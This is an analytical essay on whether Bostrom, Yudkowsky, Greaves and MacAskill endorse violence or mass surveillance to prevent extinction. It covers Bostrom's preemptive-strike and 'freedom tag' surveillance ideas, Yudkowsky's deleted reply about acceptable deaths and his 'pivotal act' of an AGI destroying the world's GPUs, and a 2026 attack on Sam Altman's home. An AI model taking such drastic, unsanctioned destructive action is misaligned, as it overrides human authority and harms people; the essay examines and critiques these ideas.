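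A policy of striking first could also make the danger worse. Bostrom warns elsewhere in the paper that nanotechnology might give rival countries strong incentives to attack first. A government that expects to be attacked for refusing regulation has a reason to hide its laboratories or strike first. Bostrom seems aware of the general problem, since he recommends moving gradually from unilateral strength to an integrated international security system.

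Bostrom's requirement to use no more force than necessary permits only the least destructive attack that would work, but the passage sets no proportionality limit beyond which even that attack would be too destructive. The requirement forbids destroying a city when bombing a laboratory in it would be enough, but nothing in the passage forbids destroying a city of two million people if no smaller attack would work. Bostrom discusses the prohibition on violating sovereignty but doesn't mention a separate one on killing civilians.

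Some non-consequentialists would still accept the strike because the threat is so large and probable. A 50% chance of extinction means 4 billion expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive, who include a million in the city. The argument therefore doesn't depend on counting future generations.

The passage is weakest on who has the authority to attack. Bostrom wants an international framework for reducing existential risk, but here he lets a powerful country judge whether its own preemptive attack is justified. A country that already has an assembler would gain a great advantage by deciding that everyone else's regulation is insufficient. This worry is harder to dismiss because Bostrom says in the next section that developments which help offence and defence equally are advantageous if "countries we identify as responsible" make them, since they increase "our technological superiority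 over our potential enemies". Later calls to impose limits on AI by force raise the same question of who decides.

### Preventing extinction or creating posthumans

In the rejoinder to Balwit, Torres says Bostrom "endorses preemptive war/violence to ensure that we create a posthuman civilization". The first half of this summary is right, but it omits Bostrom's conditions. Bostrom writes the passage in his own voice, so defenders can't say he is merely reporting what a utilitarian would conclude.

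The second half is about the purpose of the war. Bostrom's stated purpose is to prevent "the destruction of humankind". Success would also keep open the possibility of posthumans, by which he means beings with greatly enhanced abilities and much longer lives, but that would be a consequence of the war rather than its purpose.

Torres can make a better argument from Bostrom's definitions. Bostrom justifies the strike by the danger of "existential catastrophe", which in the 2002 paper also covers "crunches", futures in which human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. One example is a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world and uses surveillance or mind control to stop progress permanently. If there is a duty to strike whenever doing so would prevent any existential catastrophe, there might be a duty to bomb such a movement before it takes over, even if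 its members planned to live peacefully afterwards.

Bostrom doesn't draw that conclusion. He ties the duty to "the extreme case we have outlined", and his point about aggression depends on physical danger to the rest of the world. He also considers crunches much less probable than sudden extinction and says that they shouldn't play a dominant role in our thinking. A critic who derives support for violence for the sake of posthumans from section 9.3 has to add the premise that any means allowed for preventing extinction are also allowed for preventing permanent stagnation. The definition of existential risk makes that premise easier to accept because it covers both outcomes, but it doesn't establish the premise.

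Torres also says that Bostrom's original definition covers any event that would prevent a posthuman civilization, adding "That's it". This is inaccurate, because in two of Bostrom's four categories of existential disaster, posthumans do come into existence and the outcome is still bad. In one of his examples, a single mind running on a computer becomes enormously powerful and imposes its selfish preferences on the world.

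The purpose of a strike matters a great deal for the charge of endorsement. Many people would accept a limited strike to save everyone's life, but few would accept one to give our descendants longer lives and greater intelligence. The 2002 passage endorses a strike for the first purpose. Bostrom's framework at most implies support for the second, and other longtermists can avoid that implication. As Belfield points out in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Ord defines existential risk in terms of destroying humanity's potential and proposes a "Long Reflection" on what to do with that potential. If humanity then decided never to become posthuman, longtermists wouldn't have to regard the decision as a catastrophe.

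### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks we have avoided drawing one only by luck, and we have no way to put a ball back.

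Bostrom's main example begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. An atomic bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. He asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. Governments couldn't have kept the method secret for long or removed all the world's glass and metal, and extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to "see what would happen" would have destroyed many cities.

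The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its present state, which Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features: states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people have very diverse motives. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

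Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population (1.2 billion people out of 8 billion) or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. This threshold is well short of extinction, so a reader can accept the argument without being a longtermist.

Bostrom considers four general responses: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals much more effectively and governing the world more effectively. He thinks the first two offer limited protection. In his view, stopping all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe, though he favours delaying especially dangerous inventions. On motives, he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million (over 8,000 people) would cause mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment.

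Bostrom suggests that even halving the number of potential attackers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because we don't know how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. If the number needed is somewhere between one and 10,000, and is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten, then going from 8,000 potential attackers to 4,000 would help only if the number needed lay between those two figures. The chance of that is about 7.5%.

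### The surveillance scheme

To stop people like this, states would have to catch them while they were still preparing. Bostrom illustrates the idea with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI analyses the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or dispatch the police or a drone. People may take off the tag only in places that already have adequate sensors. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide identities until an investigation needs them. Software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom says in a note that he chose the Orwellian name deliberately, as a reminder of all the ways people could use such a system.

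Bostrom calculates that a system to monitor everyone in the world would take less than 1% of global output if its cost fell to about $140 per person per year. He doesn't claim that anyone could build it for that much in 2019. For 7.7 billion people, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year, which is below 1% of global output after adjusting for price differences between countries, but slightly above it at market exchange rates. Bostrom thinks the system might still save money by reducing crime and the cost of police, courts and prisons.

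Bostrom also mentions a harsher alternative: imprisoning people in advance if unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1% chance that they will try to destroy a city. He writes that after bombs had ruined a few great cities, there would probably be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners. This is a prediction about public opinion, and he does not say that the policy would be right. He adds in notes that a milder policy might only keep suspects away from dangerous materials, or make them wear the tags instead of going to prison.

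### What Bostrom recommends

How far Bostrom supports surveillance depends on which of his sentences one reads.

| What he does | His words in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Gives qualified support | "a pro tanto reason to support strengthening surveillance capabilities" |
| Explores | "to provide a framework for thinking about potential technology-driven civilizational vulnerabilities" |
| Declines to judge | "This paper offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments" |

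A pro tanto reason counts in favour of something, but other reasons may outweigh it. Bostrom calls the protection that surveillance and global governance would provide "a considerable reason" in their favour, and says that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of his hypothesis. In his main argument he says almost nothing about the disadvantages, explaining that they are already well known, but he later describes several, including despotism, conformity and a world government that might never allow alternatives.

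Bostrom's disclaimers are clear, but he also considers building a surveillance system in advance without fully using it, because a reliable system would take years to build and a blogger might publish a recipe for mass destruction tomorrow. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later government could put the system to full use. He discusses safeguards, such as requiring several independent parties to approve access to information. Even if the project increased the risk of totalitarianism overall, he says, "it might be worth accepting that risk".

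This endorsement is weaker than the 2002 one, since "might be worth accepting" is much less than a duty. But its condition is easier to meet. A strike requires a specific danger that will probably kill everyone, whereas the mere possibility of a black ball could make it reasonable to prepare for universal surveillance. That surveillance would also restrict billions of people who haven't done anything wrong.

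Bostrom doesn't require a democratic route to global governance either. He says that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. This recalls the coalition in his 2002 paper, although he is describing what would stabilize the world and explicitly leaves out other reasons for wanting legitimate institutions.

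Bostrom's plainest recommendation of surveillance technology is in the 2002 paper. He sees a "strong prima facie case" for pursuing several technologies, including surveillance, "as vigorously as possible". In a note, he admits that dictators could misuse surveillance but says that, on balance, these technologies still seem very worth promoting. He wants the public to be able to watch the agencies that watch them. Unlike the 2019 paper, the 2002 paper gives an overall judgment, though it concerns the technology in general, not a compulsory camera around everyone's neck.

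Longtermism may even be a reason to reject the Panopticon. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes a repressive world government. Suppose universal surveillance would remove a 5% chance of a disaster that kills 1.2 billion people but add a 1% chance of permanent tyranny. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might accept it to avoid 60 million expected deaths. A longtermist should probably refuse it, because humanity can recover from the disaster but not from the tyranny. The comparison changes if the disaster could cause extinction.

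### How readers took the proposal, and where the danger comes from

In a discussion of *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, one reader of the working paper thought the Panopticon was clearly an extreme hypothetical but predicted that people would report it as a policy recommendation. In April 2019, The Next Web (2019) called Bostrom's four responses "terrifying", although it said he wasn't endorsing the hypothesis as correct. The prediction came true later that month, when the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* that he had argued for mass surveillance in a talk at the TED conference in Vancouver.

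Bostrom told Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it observes that being able to survive black balls in general would require extremely effective policing, supported by mass surveillance, and better ways to solve global coordination problems. He also acknowledged "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". In a 2021 essay for Aeon, he and Matthew van der Merwe repeated the paper's closing advice that people who can influence policing or global governance should consider that fundamental changes to them might be the only general solution.

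Torres writes that the 2019 paper contains an "apparent endorsement" of invasive global surveillance, though Bostrom declines to make an overall judgment. Torres also writes that Bostrom argues we should "seriously consider" such a system, which is accurate. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of the proposal, its author conceded having been "a little sloppy" in describing the plan and agreed that Bostrom's case is pro tanto.

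Torres discussed similar ideas before becoming a critic of longtermism, in a podcast interview called *Torres on Existential Risk, Omnicidal Agents and Superintelligence*. It includes a chapter called "Making the case for mass surveillance" and another on false positives and dystopian governance. Discussing the case for surveillance doesn't make someone a supporter of it, so Bostrom's vignette alone is poor evidence of his views. His statements about which risks might be worth accepting are better evidence.

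In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Belfield argues that longtermists can reject the proposal because Bostrom has a "mistaken threat model". Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate change have come largely from state militaries and large companies, and Belfield expects the same of future dangers from biotechnology and AI. He thinks individuals and small groups pose much smaller risks, so the benefits of watching everyone wouldn't outweigh the drawbacks.

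Historical evidence supports Belfield, but it can't resolve the dispute, because Bostrom asks what would happen if mass killing became easy. He notes that Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Some small groups therefore have the motive and lack only the means. Belfield calls a world in which anyone with a microwave could have a nuclear weapon a "contrived hypothetical". That criticism concerns how likely Bostrom's scenario is, not what governments should do if it happens.

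Bostrom concedes a point that strengthens the objection. He says it is less clear how domestic surveillance would help when the danger comes from powerful states, and that the bloodiest wars have depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. He thinks that without a reliable way to settle international disputes, stronger surveillance and policing could easily make such dangers worse. If Belfield is right about where the main threats come from, freedom tags would give more power to the governments most likely to cause a catastrophe.

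## Yudkowsky's remarks on how much death or destruction would be worth accepting

Eliezer Yudkowsky's most notorious remark about acceptable deaths is a two-sentence Twitter reply that he later deleted. He has also described a drastic scenario in a long essay on AI and proposed a treaty that governments would enforce with missiles. A writer commits himself to much less in a quick reply than in a policy he wants governments to adopt, but critics quote all three as his considered view of what is permissible.

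### The reply about survivors

The exchange took place around 1 April 2023, three days after TIME magazine published Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. The article urged countries to ban large AI training runs and to bomb rogue data centres if necessary. Somebody asked him, "How many people are allowed to die to prevent AGI?" AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Yudkowsky thinks building it under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone.

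Torres reprinted Yudkowsky's answer in Truthdig later that year. Yudkowsky said there would need to be "enough survivors on Earth in close contact to form a viable reproductive population", with some room to spare and a sustainable food supply. "So long as that's true," he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday." He reportedly deleted the reply because he worried people would think he was advocating a nuclear first strike.

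Torres calculated how many deaths Yudkowsky's answer would allow. Estimates of the smallest viable population range from 150 to 40,000 people, and about 8.054 billion people were alive at the time. Even on the higher estimate, 99.9995% of them could die. Torres concludes that Yudkowsky would accept over eight billion deaths to preserve the hope of settling space.

Yudkowsky was asked what would be permissible, and he answered with a limit. People often give permission this way. If the crew of a sinking ship ask how much cargo they may throw overboard and the captain answers, "Keep enough food to reach port," the captain has told them they may throw out the rest.

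Some defenders read the reply as only a comparison of outcomes, like Parfit's, in which a war with survivors is better than extinction. The sentence about the stars fits that reading because it explains why survivors matter so much. But Yudkowsky didn't reject the word "allowed" or mention any other limit, so Torres can reasonably read the reply as accepting the deaths. Yudkowsky didn't say who may cause them. Under the policy he had just proposed, the nuclear attack would come from a country retaliating against a conventional strike.

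Torres's summary also leaves out that the deaths would be accepted to prevent AGI from killing everyone. If AGI were certain to do so, a war with 40,000 survivors would be the better outcome even if only people now alive counted. If extinction were less than certain, the answer would depend heavily on how much humanity's long-term future counts. Counting only people now alive, the war would be worth accepting only if the chance of extinction without it were above 99.9995%. If the long-term future is what matters, and the survivors have a 60% chance of rebuilding, that chance would only need to be above 40%.

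Running a risk of war is much easier to defend than accepting the deaths themselves. A 10% chance of a war that kills four billion people means 400 million expected deaths. A 5% chance of extinction means the same number, even without counting future generations. Yudkowsky proposed running a risk of this kind, whereas the question on Twitter was about accepting the deaths.

In October 2025 Torres returned to Yudkowsky's motives in a Truthdig article, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. The article responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky published that year with Nate Soares. Torres points out that Yudkowsky and Soares's institute still wants humanity to build superhuman AI once it knows how to do so safely, and has said that never building it "would be tragic". Torres infers that the two men would call this outcome an existential catastrophe.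 They may well think so, but wanting superhuman AI eventually does not mean they would be willing to sacrifice people for it.

Another of Yudkowsky's replies is harder to defend. Someone asked whether he would have supported bombing the Wuhan centre that studied pathogens in 2019. He thought there was roughly a 50% chance that the centre had killed a few million people. "If I can do it secretly, I probably do", he wrote, and then he would "throw up a lot". If people were going to see it, he said, it would not be worth the damage to his credibility on AGI.

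Here Yudkowsky imagines using force himself, without any government's authority, and his reason for not doing it openly is practical. He also imagines going back in time with knowledge nobody had in 2019, and jokes that he could think of better uses for a time machine. Torres quotes the joke but then summarizes the reply as saying that Yudkowsky would "probably" bomb laboratories in Wuhan, which sounds like something he might still do.

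### Pivotal acts and burning GPUs

Yudkowsky had expressed similar ideas at greater length in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster that he published in June 2022. He argues that it isn't enough for one careful group to build a safe AGI, because about five others will be able to build a deadly one within two years. He concludes that the careful group must use its AGI for a "pivotal act", a single drastic act that stops everyone else from building one that destroys the world.

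Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips companies use to train AI, and in his scenario the AGI would build microscopic machines to find and destroy them. He writes that he doesn't advocate this, because it would be needlessly difficult to do safely. He offers it as "a mild overestimate" of how powerful the AGI would have to be. He says he chose an example he could disown because every pivotal act he knows of is outside the range of ideas the public will consider.

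Yudkowsky disowns the example of burning the chips, but he still says that somebody must do something nearly as drastic, which amounts to recommending destruction without specifying the target. He also admits that if burning the chips were the least drastic act that would work, it would be the correct answer and he couldn't deny advocating it.

To explain how little he means by "safe", Yudkowsky also writes in the essay that if a powerful AGI could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, "I'll take it". He is complaining about how poor the prospects for safe AGI are, not advising anyone to take that risk, though the figure looks appalling by itself. But he adds that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", alignment being the problem of making AI do what people want. He wrote that almost ten months before the reply on Twitter,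 so the reply wasn't just a careless answer to a hostile question.

Some people who share his fear of extinction rejected the plan. Andrew Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, agrees that AGI could kill everyone, and that one of the other projects probably will if the world lets them continue. But he denies that the first group to build a safe AGI should therefore attack the others' hardware. He says a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has AGI, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the whole industry. He thinks the case for a pivotal act wrongly assumes that the company must do everything itself.

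Critch also expects the plan to do harm before anyone carries it out. He thinks it would attract staff who are hostile to other institutions and who would eventually distrust one another too. Rival companies would fear for their property and physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. Critch does want humanity to have ways of disabling computers in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, but he doesn't want AI companies to be the ones planning to use them.

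One reader replied that supporters of pivotal acts are mainly more pessimistic about persuading institutions, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Critch answered in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that many people and institutions could share the work. He conceded that this takes more coordination, but thought it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks.

Critch had often met people who said that an AI lab should "melt all the chip fabs" (chip factories) but said, when he pressed them, that they didn't mean it. He had also met at least a dozen who did mean such things. Torres describes leaked minutes from an AI safety workshop in Berkeley in late 2022, in which somebody proposed mailing bombs to two AI companies, followed by "lol", and somebody wrote "We kill all AI researchers". Torres says it isn't clear how serious they were. Neither account shows that these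 people got their ideas from Yudkowsky, but Critch's does show that some people in his circles sincerely recommended what Yudkowsky had offered only as an illustration.

### Ranking outcomes in a policy debate

The AI researcher Richard Ngo described the more general problem in *Policy discussions follow strong contextualizing norms* (April 2023). Philosophers who compare outcomes usually follow what he calls decoupling norms, which means they judge a claim separately from anything it might suggest. A philosopher can say that a child's accidental death is worse than an old person's murder, all else equal, without colleagues taking this as support for killing old people. In policy debates, listeners expect speakers to address what their claims might suggest. If a speaker doesn't, Ngo thinks listeners can often reasonably take "X is worse than Y" as support for causing Y to avoid X.

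Yudkowsky gives several reasons why someone might prefer a war to another outcome and still refuse to start one. They might have a moral rule against starting wars, or worry about encouraging other wars. They might have the power to start it only because people trusted them not to. Or they might think it wrong to act alone when many others disagree about the danger.

Yudkowsky's reply about survivors includes none of these reasons. In a philosophy seminar, nobody would conclude from this that he rejected them. But he was answering in public about a policy he had proposed a few days earlier, and Torres read him as people normally read someone in a policy debate. The two-sentence reply is too short to be good evidence of everything Yudkowsky believes about killing, but it suggests that he was willing to discuss billions of deaths without mentioning any moral limit except the survival of the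 species.

### Force by states and violence by individuals

Ngo adds that people readily discuss force between states but have a strong taboo against advocating violence by individuals, and he asks them not to confuse the two. This distinction became urgent on 10 April 2026, when someone attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman with a Molotov cocktail. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that a suspect faced a charge of attempted murder.

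Three days later Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argues that lawful force differs from other violence because people can predict and avoid it, as they avoid prison by paying their taxes. He wants a treaty that confines the most powerful AI chips to a limited number of data centres under international supervision. His example of a violator is North Korea, which he believes has about 50 nuclear weapons. If it stole chips, built a secret data centre and ignored every warning, he would want other countries to destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, despite the threat of nuclear retaliation. He rejects any first use of nuclear weapons and says that people who quote him as proposing to "nuke" data centres made it up.

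This commits him to much more than the Twitter reply does, because he wants governments to adopt the policy and explains when they should use force. His endorsement is conditional, like Bostrom's. It also brings him closer to Critch's view of who should act, since states would enforce an open agreement instead of one company overpowering the rest.

Yudkowsky's main argument against violence by individuals is that it wouldn't work. If one executive disappeared, another would take over, and if one company failed, its competitors would buy the chips. He says that shutting down 5% of AI research would only delay everyone's death slightly, not save 5% of humanity. He also argues that attacks reduce public sympathy for a movement. He compares violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however desperate the parent is. He says he hopes to save everyone, "Sam Altman too".

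A reader objected that the puppy analogy doesn't capture how an attacker might think. Puppies have nothing to do with cancer, but Altman has some influence over AI, so an attacker might hope to gain time. To someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives, even a small delay could seem worth a killing. The argument against the killing then depends on how much it would harm the movement. Suppose an attack reduced the risk of extinction by one in a million but made a treaty 0.01 percentage points less likely. If the treaty would have cut the risk by 50 percentage points, the reduced chance of a treaty would add 50 in a million to the risk, far more than the attack removed.

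The evidence for that harm is weaker than Yudkowsky implies. Another reader, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80% confident that violent ones don't work but only 40% confident that they backfire. Others cited the American Revolution, or suspected that researchers are reluctant to publish evidence that violence succeeds. One argued that when people have no lawful recourse, we shouldn't hope that sane people will refrain from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. A side constraint against killing would rule out lethal violence regardless of these estimates.

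### What critics and defenders made of the attack

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who also fears extinction, states such a constraint in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), where he says that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective". He reprints many critics' posts from the days around the attack, which together make all three charges. One user assumed that Yudkowsky loved the attack. Another told Yudkowsky that he had already called it moral to "nuke other countries", so "your views justify violence of any kind". A third said that people who promote the idea of AI ending humanity "are contributing to this".

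The first post contradicts everything Yudkowsky wrote that week. The second misstates his policy and also depends on the premise that an attack would reduce the danger, which he denies. Soares's reply to such reasoning was that "[h]igh stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones."

Several critics answered that someone who calls violence ineffective must be willing to use it if it worked. Mowshowitz calls this perhaps the worst argument, because people stress the practical point when they take the moral one for granted. An uncle who tells his nephew that robbing banks doesn't pay isn't admitting that he would rob one if it did. The suspicion is less unfair in Yudkowsky's case, because he said in the Wuhan reply that he would probably use violence if he could do so secretly.

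The charge of influence depends on the attacker's motives, and little is known about them. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both protest groups condemned the attack and denied that the suspect had ever been a member. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The group said that none contained an explicit call to violence, though it had flagged one as "ambiguous". If he is guilty, talk of extinction may have pushed him towards violence, or he may have sought out the server because he was already frightened and angry.

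Mowshowitz says a group isn't responsible for everyone who posts on its server, but he tells activists to stop calling AI developers murderers or saying that the labs brought the violence on themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted someone who thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community. That person also warned that people can misinterpret arguments about such high stakes as "justification for extreme action" and called for continued work to prevent radicalization.

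## When surrounding text and other writings answer a quotation

Defenders often answer a quotation by restoring words that a critic cut, pointing to an assumption earlier in the paper, or citing something else that the author wrote or did. How well this answers the critic depends on what the critic alleged.

Suppose a landlord writes to a friend, "If profit were all that mattered, I'd burn the building down for the insurance," and a newspaper prints only the second half. The missing words show that the landlord doesn't want a fire, but they also confirm that anyone who cares only about profit has a reason to start one. Printing them later can't undo the harm if a reader has already burned down his own building after reading the shortened quotation.

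| Kind of context | Endorsement | Implication | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A condition cut from the sentence | Answers it if the author doesn't accept the condition | Answers it only for people who reject the condition | Little help |
| Assumptions stated earlier in the paper | Answers it unless the author also defends the conclusion without them | Narrows it to people who share them | Little help |
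| Contrary statements elsewhere | Often answers it | Answers it only if the doctrine includes the prohibition | Helps if believers read and obey them |
| The author's conduct | Some evidence against it | No help | Evidence about one believer |
| Later revision | Shows what the author thinks now | Can answer it for the new version | Helps only from then on |

### "For standard utilitarians"

The clearest case of a quotation that leaves out a condition comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste." He estimates that if humanity is going to settle the galaxies around us, each second of delay loses the chance of more than ten trillion human lives, even without counting minds running on computers. A utilitarian might conclude that we should develop technology as fast as possible.

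Bostrom thinks safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny share of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of that future. He concludes that, for standard utilitarians, "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk.

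Torres quoted the second phrase without the first. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Balwit calls the missing condition crucial because Bostrom was exploring what follows from one ethical view, not endorsing it. As Balwit reproduces it, Torres's quotation also has an ellipsis where Bostrom wrote "consequently", which showed that he was drawing a conclusion from earlier premises.

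The rest of the paper supports Balwit. Bostrom then considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. If nobody alive today can expect to benefit from settling space, he says, the main loss from sudden extinction would be about 40 years of life for each of six billion people. That would be a large disaster, but comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it wouldn't take priority over everything else. If some people alive today might live long enough to benefit, this utilitarian has to balance safety against speed. The condition that Torres cut therefore affects what this utilitarian should prioritize.

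More context also supports Torres a little. Bostrom writes that utilitarians aren't the only ones who should strongly oppose astronomical waste. He thinks people who value friendship, beauty or noble character should too, as long as they add up value across people and don't discount the future. A critic could fairly have written that Bostrom considers the loss enormous on many moral views and thinks utilitarians should make preventing it their first priority.

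Torres replies that they are criticising Bostrom's view, not Bostrom himself, and that Singer also writes about the view in this way. They add that total utilitarianism is integral to the longtermism that comes from Bostrom and largely motivates the astronomical waste argument. This is a fair defence of the charge that the view has this implication, since restoring the condition "for standard utilitarians" only confirms what utilitarianism implies. But a critic of utilitarianism has good reason to keep those words, because they name the doctrine under criticism. Later in the same rejoinder, Torres again omits the condition when describing the loss of a posthuman future as what "we must avoid, priority one, two, three, and four".

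Balwit goes further and says that Bostrom "is not even a consequentialist". In a note, Balwit links to three of his papers, on infinite ethics, on an imaginary mugger who exploits expected value reasoning, and on human dignity, but doesn't point to a passage in any of them. Torres reports finding no such statement in those papers. An author can raise problems for a theory and still accept it, so the papers' subjects don't show whether Bostrom is a consequentialist. Balwit worked at Bostrom's institute and may well have known his views, but a reader can't check that from the note.

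Torres also points out that someone can be a consequentialist while denying it, but this isn't evidence that Bostrom is one. Bostrom's moral theory matters less than either side suggests. If he isn't a consequentialist, the charge that he endorses whatever utilitarians should do is weaker. But people who aren't consequentialists can endorse force too, and in 2002 he called a preemptive attack a responsibility.

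### Assumptions stated earlier in a paper

Balwit similarly complains that Torres cuts the assumptions that frame Greaves and MacAskill's conclusions. One of these is total utilitarianism, but in the 2019 version of their paper Greaves and MacAskill say that they assume it "mainly for elegance of exposition" and that their case probably doesn't depend on it.

Anyone who restores the assumptions should therefore restore that explanation as well. Bostrom's condition limits his conclusion to utilitarians, whereas Greaves and MacAskill use their assumptions to simplify a calculation whose result they defend more generally. A physicist who ignores air resistance, and then shows that it would hardly change the answer, is still committed to that answer. Greaves and MacAskill also state their own view, calling the neglect of the very long-term future "a grave moral error" in 2019 and "a serious mistake"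 in 2021. Balwit's point does limit what Torres can achieve by attacking total utilitarianism, since the argument might hold without it.

Greaves and MacAskill frame the 2021 version as a comparison between the best that we can do for the near future and the best that we can do for the far future "without net near-future harm". For part of their proof, they remove every option that does net harm in the near future. So their central comparison never weighs a massacre today against a better world in a million years. But "net" makes this weaker than a side constraint, because a policy that killed one person and saved two would do no net harm and would remain among the options.

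### The author's conduct

A person's conduct, such as Beckstead's donations to the poor, is evidence of their attitudes, but it can do little to answer a charge about what their reasoning implies. In a 2021 review of Ord's *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books, for example, the reviewer calls Ord an admirable man who has pledged to live on £18,000 a year and give away the rest, and who signed over his earnings from the book to charity. The reviewer still argues that Ord's reasoning threatens to make us "moral slaves" to the future.

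The argument starts from Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe this century. If that risk never changed, humanity could expect to last another six centuries. Permanently halving it would raise that to twelve. Removing all human-made risks would leave only a natural risk of one in 10,000 per century, and humanity could then expect to last 10,000 centuries. Making the future safer therefore means there is more of it to protect, so the reviewer thinks Ord's approach could demand almost any sacrifice. It would also lead us to worry relatively less about harms that humanity can survive, such as climate change. The reviewer admits that Ord doesn't say this explicitly, but holds that it is "implied by his way of thinking".

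Neither how Ord spends his money nor his practical proposals, which the reviewer finds sensible and fairly cheap, can answer that objection. Ord would have to find a mistake in the reasoning or add a limit on what we can be required to do for the future. In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill left room for such a limit, though they doubted that any rich society was close to it.

Balwit extends the defence from one author to longtermists as a group, saying that many give regularly to charity and a significant portion are vegetarian or vegan out of concern for animals. This is relevant to the charge of influence, but Balwit also says that people often came to longtermism because they already wanted to reduce suffering. If so, their kindness may show what sort of person longtermism has attracted so far, rather than how it affects people who believe it.

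### The sentence about ignoring a thousand years

Greaves and MacAskill's paper is the main example of later revision. They marked the September 2019 version "Work in Progress", and critics often quote a sentence from it. Greaves and MacAskill write that, when evaluating actions, "we can in the first instance often simply ignore all the effects" of the first 100 or even 1,000 years. They add that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers".

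The sentence has two qualifications, "often" and "in the first instance". Greaves and MacAskill are describing a way to find the best option, and they don't say that people alive now matter less. Someone looking for a flat might likewise ignore the kitchens while narrowing the listings by rent, then look at the kitchens in the few that are left. But if the near future only breaks ties, considering it at the second stage will rarely change the result.

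Torres kept both qualifications when quoting the sentence in a long version of the Current Affairs article. The quotation follows a calculation that a minute fraction of 10²³ future people is ten billion, and Torres concludes that longtermists should focus on people in the far future rather than on those in extreme poverty today. Vaden Masrani, who criticized the paper in 2020, also quoted the sentence, but introduced it by describing a philosophy under which we should "simply ignore the consequences" of our actions over that period. The paraphrase omits both qualifications, although readers could see them in the quotation a few lines below.

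Greaves and MacAskill were less careful in their abstract, which *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)* reproduces. They wrote that "for decision purposes, we can often simply ignore shorter-run effects". This sentence omits "in the first instance" and is about making decisions, not just evaluating actions, so critics had some reason to take it as advice.

In the 2021 version, the sentence is gone from the introduction and from the section that defines the thesis. Greaves and MacAskill come closest to it when they write that, where part of their thesis is true, people can find the near-best options by looking "in the first instance only" at effects on the far future. The method is almost the same, since it leaves out the near future at that stage. But the words "simply ignore" and the remark about tie-breakers are gone too. They now add that their claims are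 only comparative, and that they don't think the benefits available in the near future are small in absolute terms.

They give no reason for the change in either place. A reader's list of differences, *The case for strong longtermism June 2021 update*, covers the new definition, the new replies to objections and even a change of terminology from "attractor state" to "persistent state", but not this sentence. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen, who had written a response to the 2019 version, warns that his quotations may not match how Greaves and MacAskill "now prefer to present their arguments", but he doesn't say that they changed their minds. The new definition may have made the sentence unnecessary, since its purpose was to explain a phrase in the old one.

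The revision came out on 14 June 2021 and the Current Affairs article in July, so Torres was quoting a version Greaves and MacAskill had just replaced. A magazine essay can take longer than that to reach print, so Torres may have written it before the revision came out. Critics can still quote the 2019 sentence as something Greaves and MacAskill once wrote, if they give its date and mention the later version.

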